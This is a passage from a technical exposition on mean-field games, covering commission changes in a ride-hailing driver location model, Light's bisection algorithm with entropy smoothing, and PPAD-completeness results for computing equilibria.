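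This matters less for the rows with equal commissions. Raising both rates from 15 to 20 per cent multiplies every payoff by 0.80/0.85. The values of staying and moving shrink by the same factor, so the same strategies remain optimal and every equilibrium at the old rate has a counterpart at the new one. In each, drivers' revenue falls by 1 − 0.80/0.85 = 5.88 per cent and the platform's rises by a third. These figures follow from arithmetic alone and are correct unless drivers also switch to a different equilibrium.

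Unequal rates change the relative value of the two demand levels, so drivers may move. The computed response is small, with total revenue falling by at most 0.04 per cent.

The percentages are based on revenues of roughly $640 per driver per hour, which appear to be about twenty times too high. Yang and colleagues estimate that riders in a region pay $12,000 an hour, which would be $30 for each of its 400 drivers, but the model multiplies this figure by the square root of the number of drivers. Such a scaling error does not affect the percentages.

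### How hard the computation can be

Bisection also works in games where agents respond to a single number m, such as average output. Light uses an entropy reward to make the agents' strategy a continuous function of m, then uses bisection to search for a value of m that the resulting population reproduces. This requires neither a contraction nor a unique equilibrium. In Light's two-state example, the population generates 1 − m in response to m. The first bisection step finds the equilibrium m = ½, while simple iteration cycles around it.

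An agent loses little from the smoothing if the entropy weight is small. With two actions, a weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95, the loss in lifetime payoff is at most (0.01 × ln 2)/0.05, or about 0.14. If payoffs go up to 1 per period, lifetime payoffs go up to 20.

With several aggregates, a sign change no longer locates a solution. Light divides the space of aggregates into small simplices, as in the proof of Brouwer's theorem by Sperner's lemma, and the approximation improves as the grid gets finer. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of aggregates.

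Computer scientists have a class for such problems, called PPAD. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes it as containing problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a specific combinatorial principle. In a finite directed graph where every node has at most one edge in and one edge out, a path that begins at one node must end at another. Following the path will find that end, but a short computer program can describe a graph with exponentially many nodes, so the walk may take exponentially long. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

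Yardim and colleagues prove PPAD-completeness for three problems about mean-field games with finitely many states and actions:

- **Stationary distributions.** The strategy is given, and the transition probabilities depend on the population distribution. The task is to find a distribution that one period of play changes by at most ε divided by the number of states, in any state. This is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε > 0, even though nobody has to optimise anything.
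- **Equilibria with a finite horizon.** Strategies and distributions may change over time, and transitions do not depend on the population. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when rewards are Lipschitz-continuous in the distribution.
- **The same problem with linear rewards.** It remains PPAD-complete when rewards are linear in the distribution.

None of these problems has a polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in PPAD has one. The results concern the worst case, so particular games may still be easy to solve. They are also compatible with Light's algorithm, which fixes the number of aggregates in advance. The proof for stationary distributions turns a circuit into a game with a separate state for each gate, so the number of aggregates through which the population affects transitions grows with the circuit.

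The difficulty with stationary distributions does not arise in the location game, because we can find κ(ξ) by bisection and then π by solving linear equations. Finding ξ is the hard part, because each additional resource level adds another threshold to the search. The three theorems do not establish how much harder this search becomes as the number of levels grows, since they concern games of a different form.
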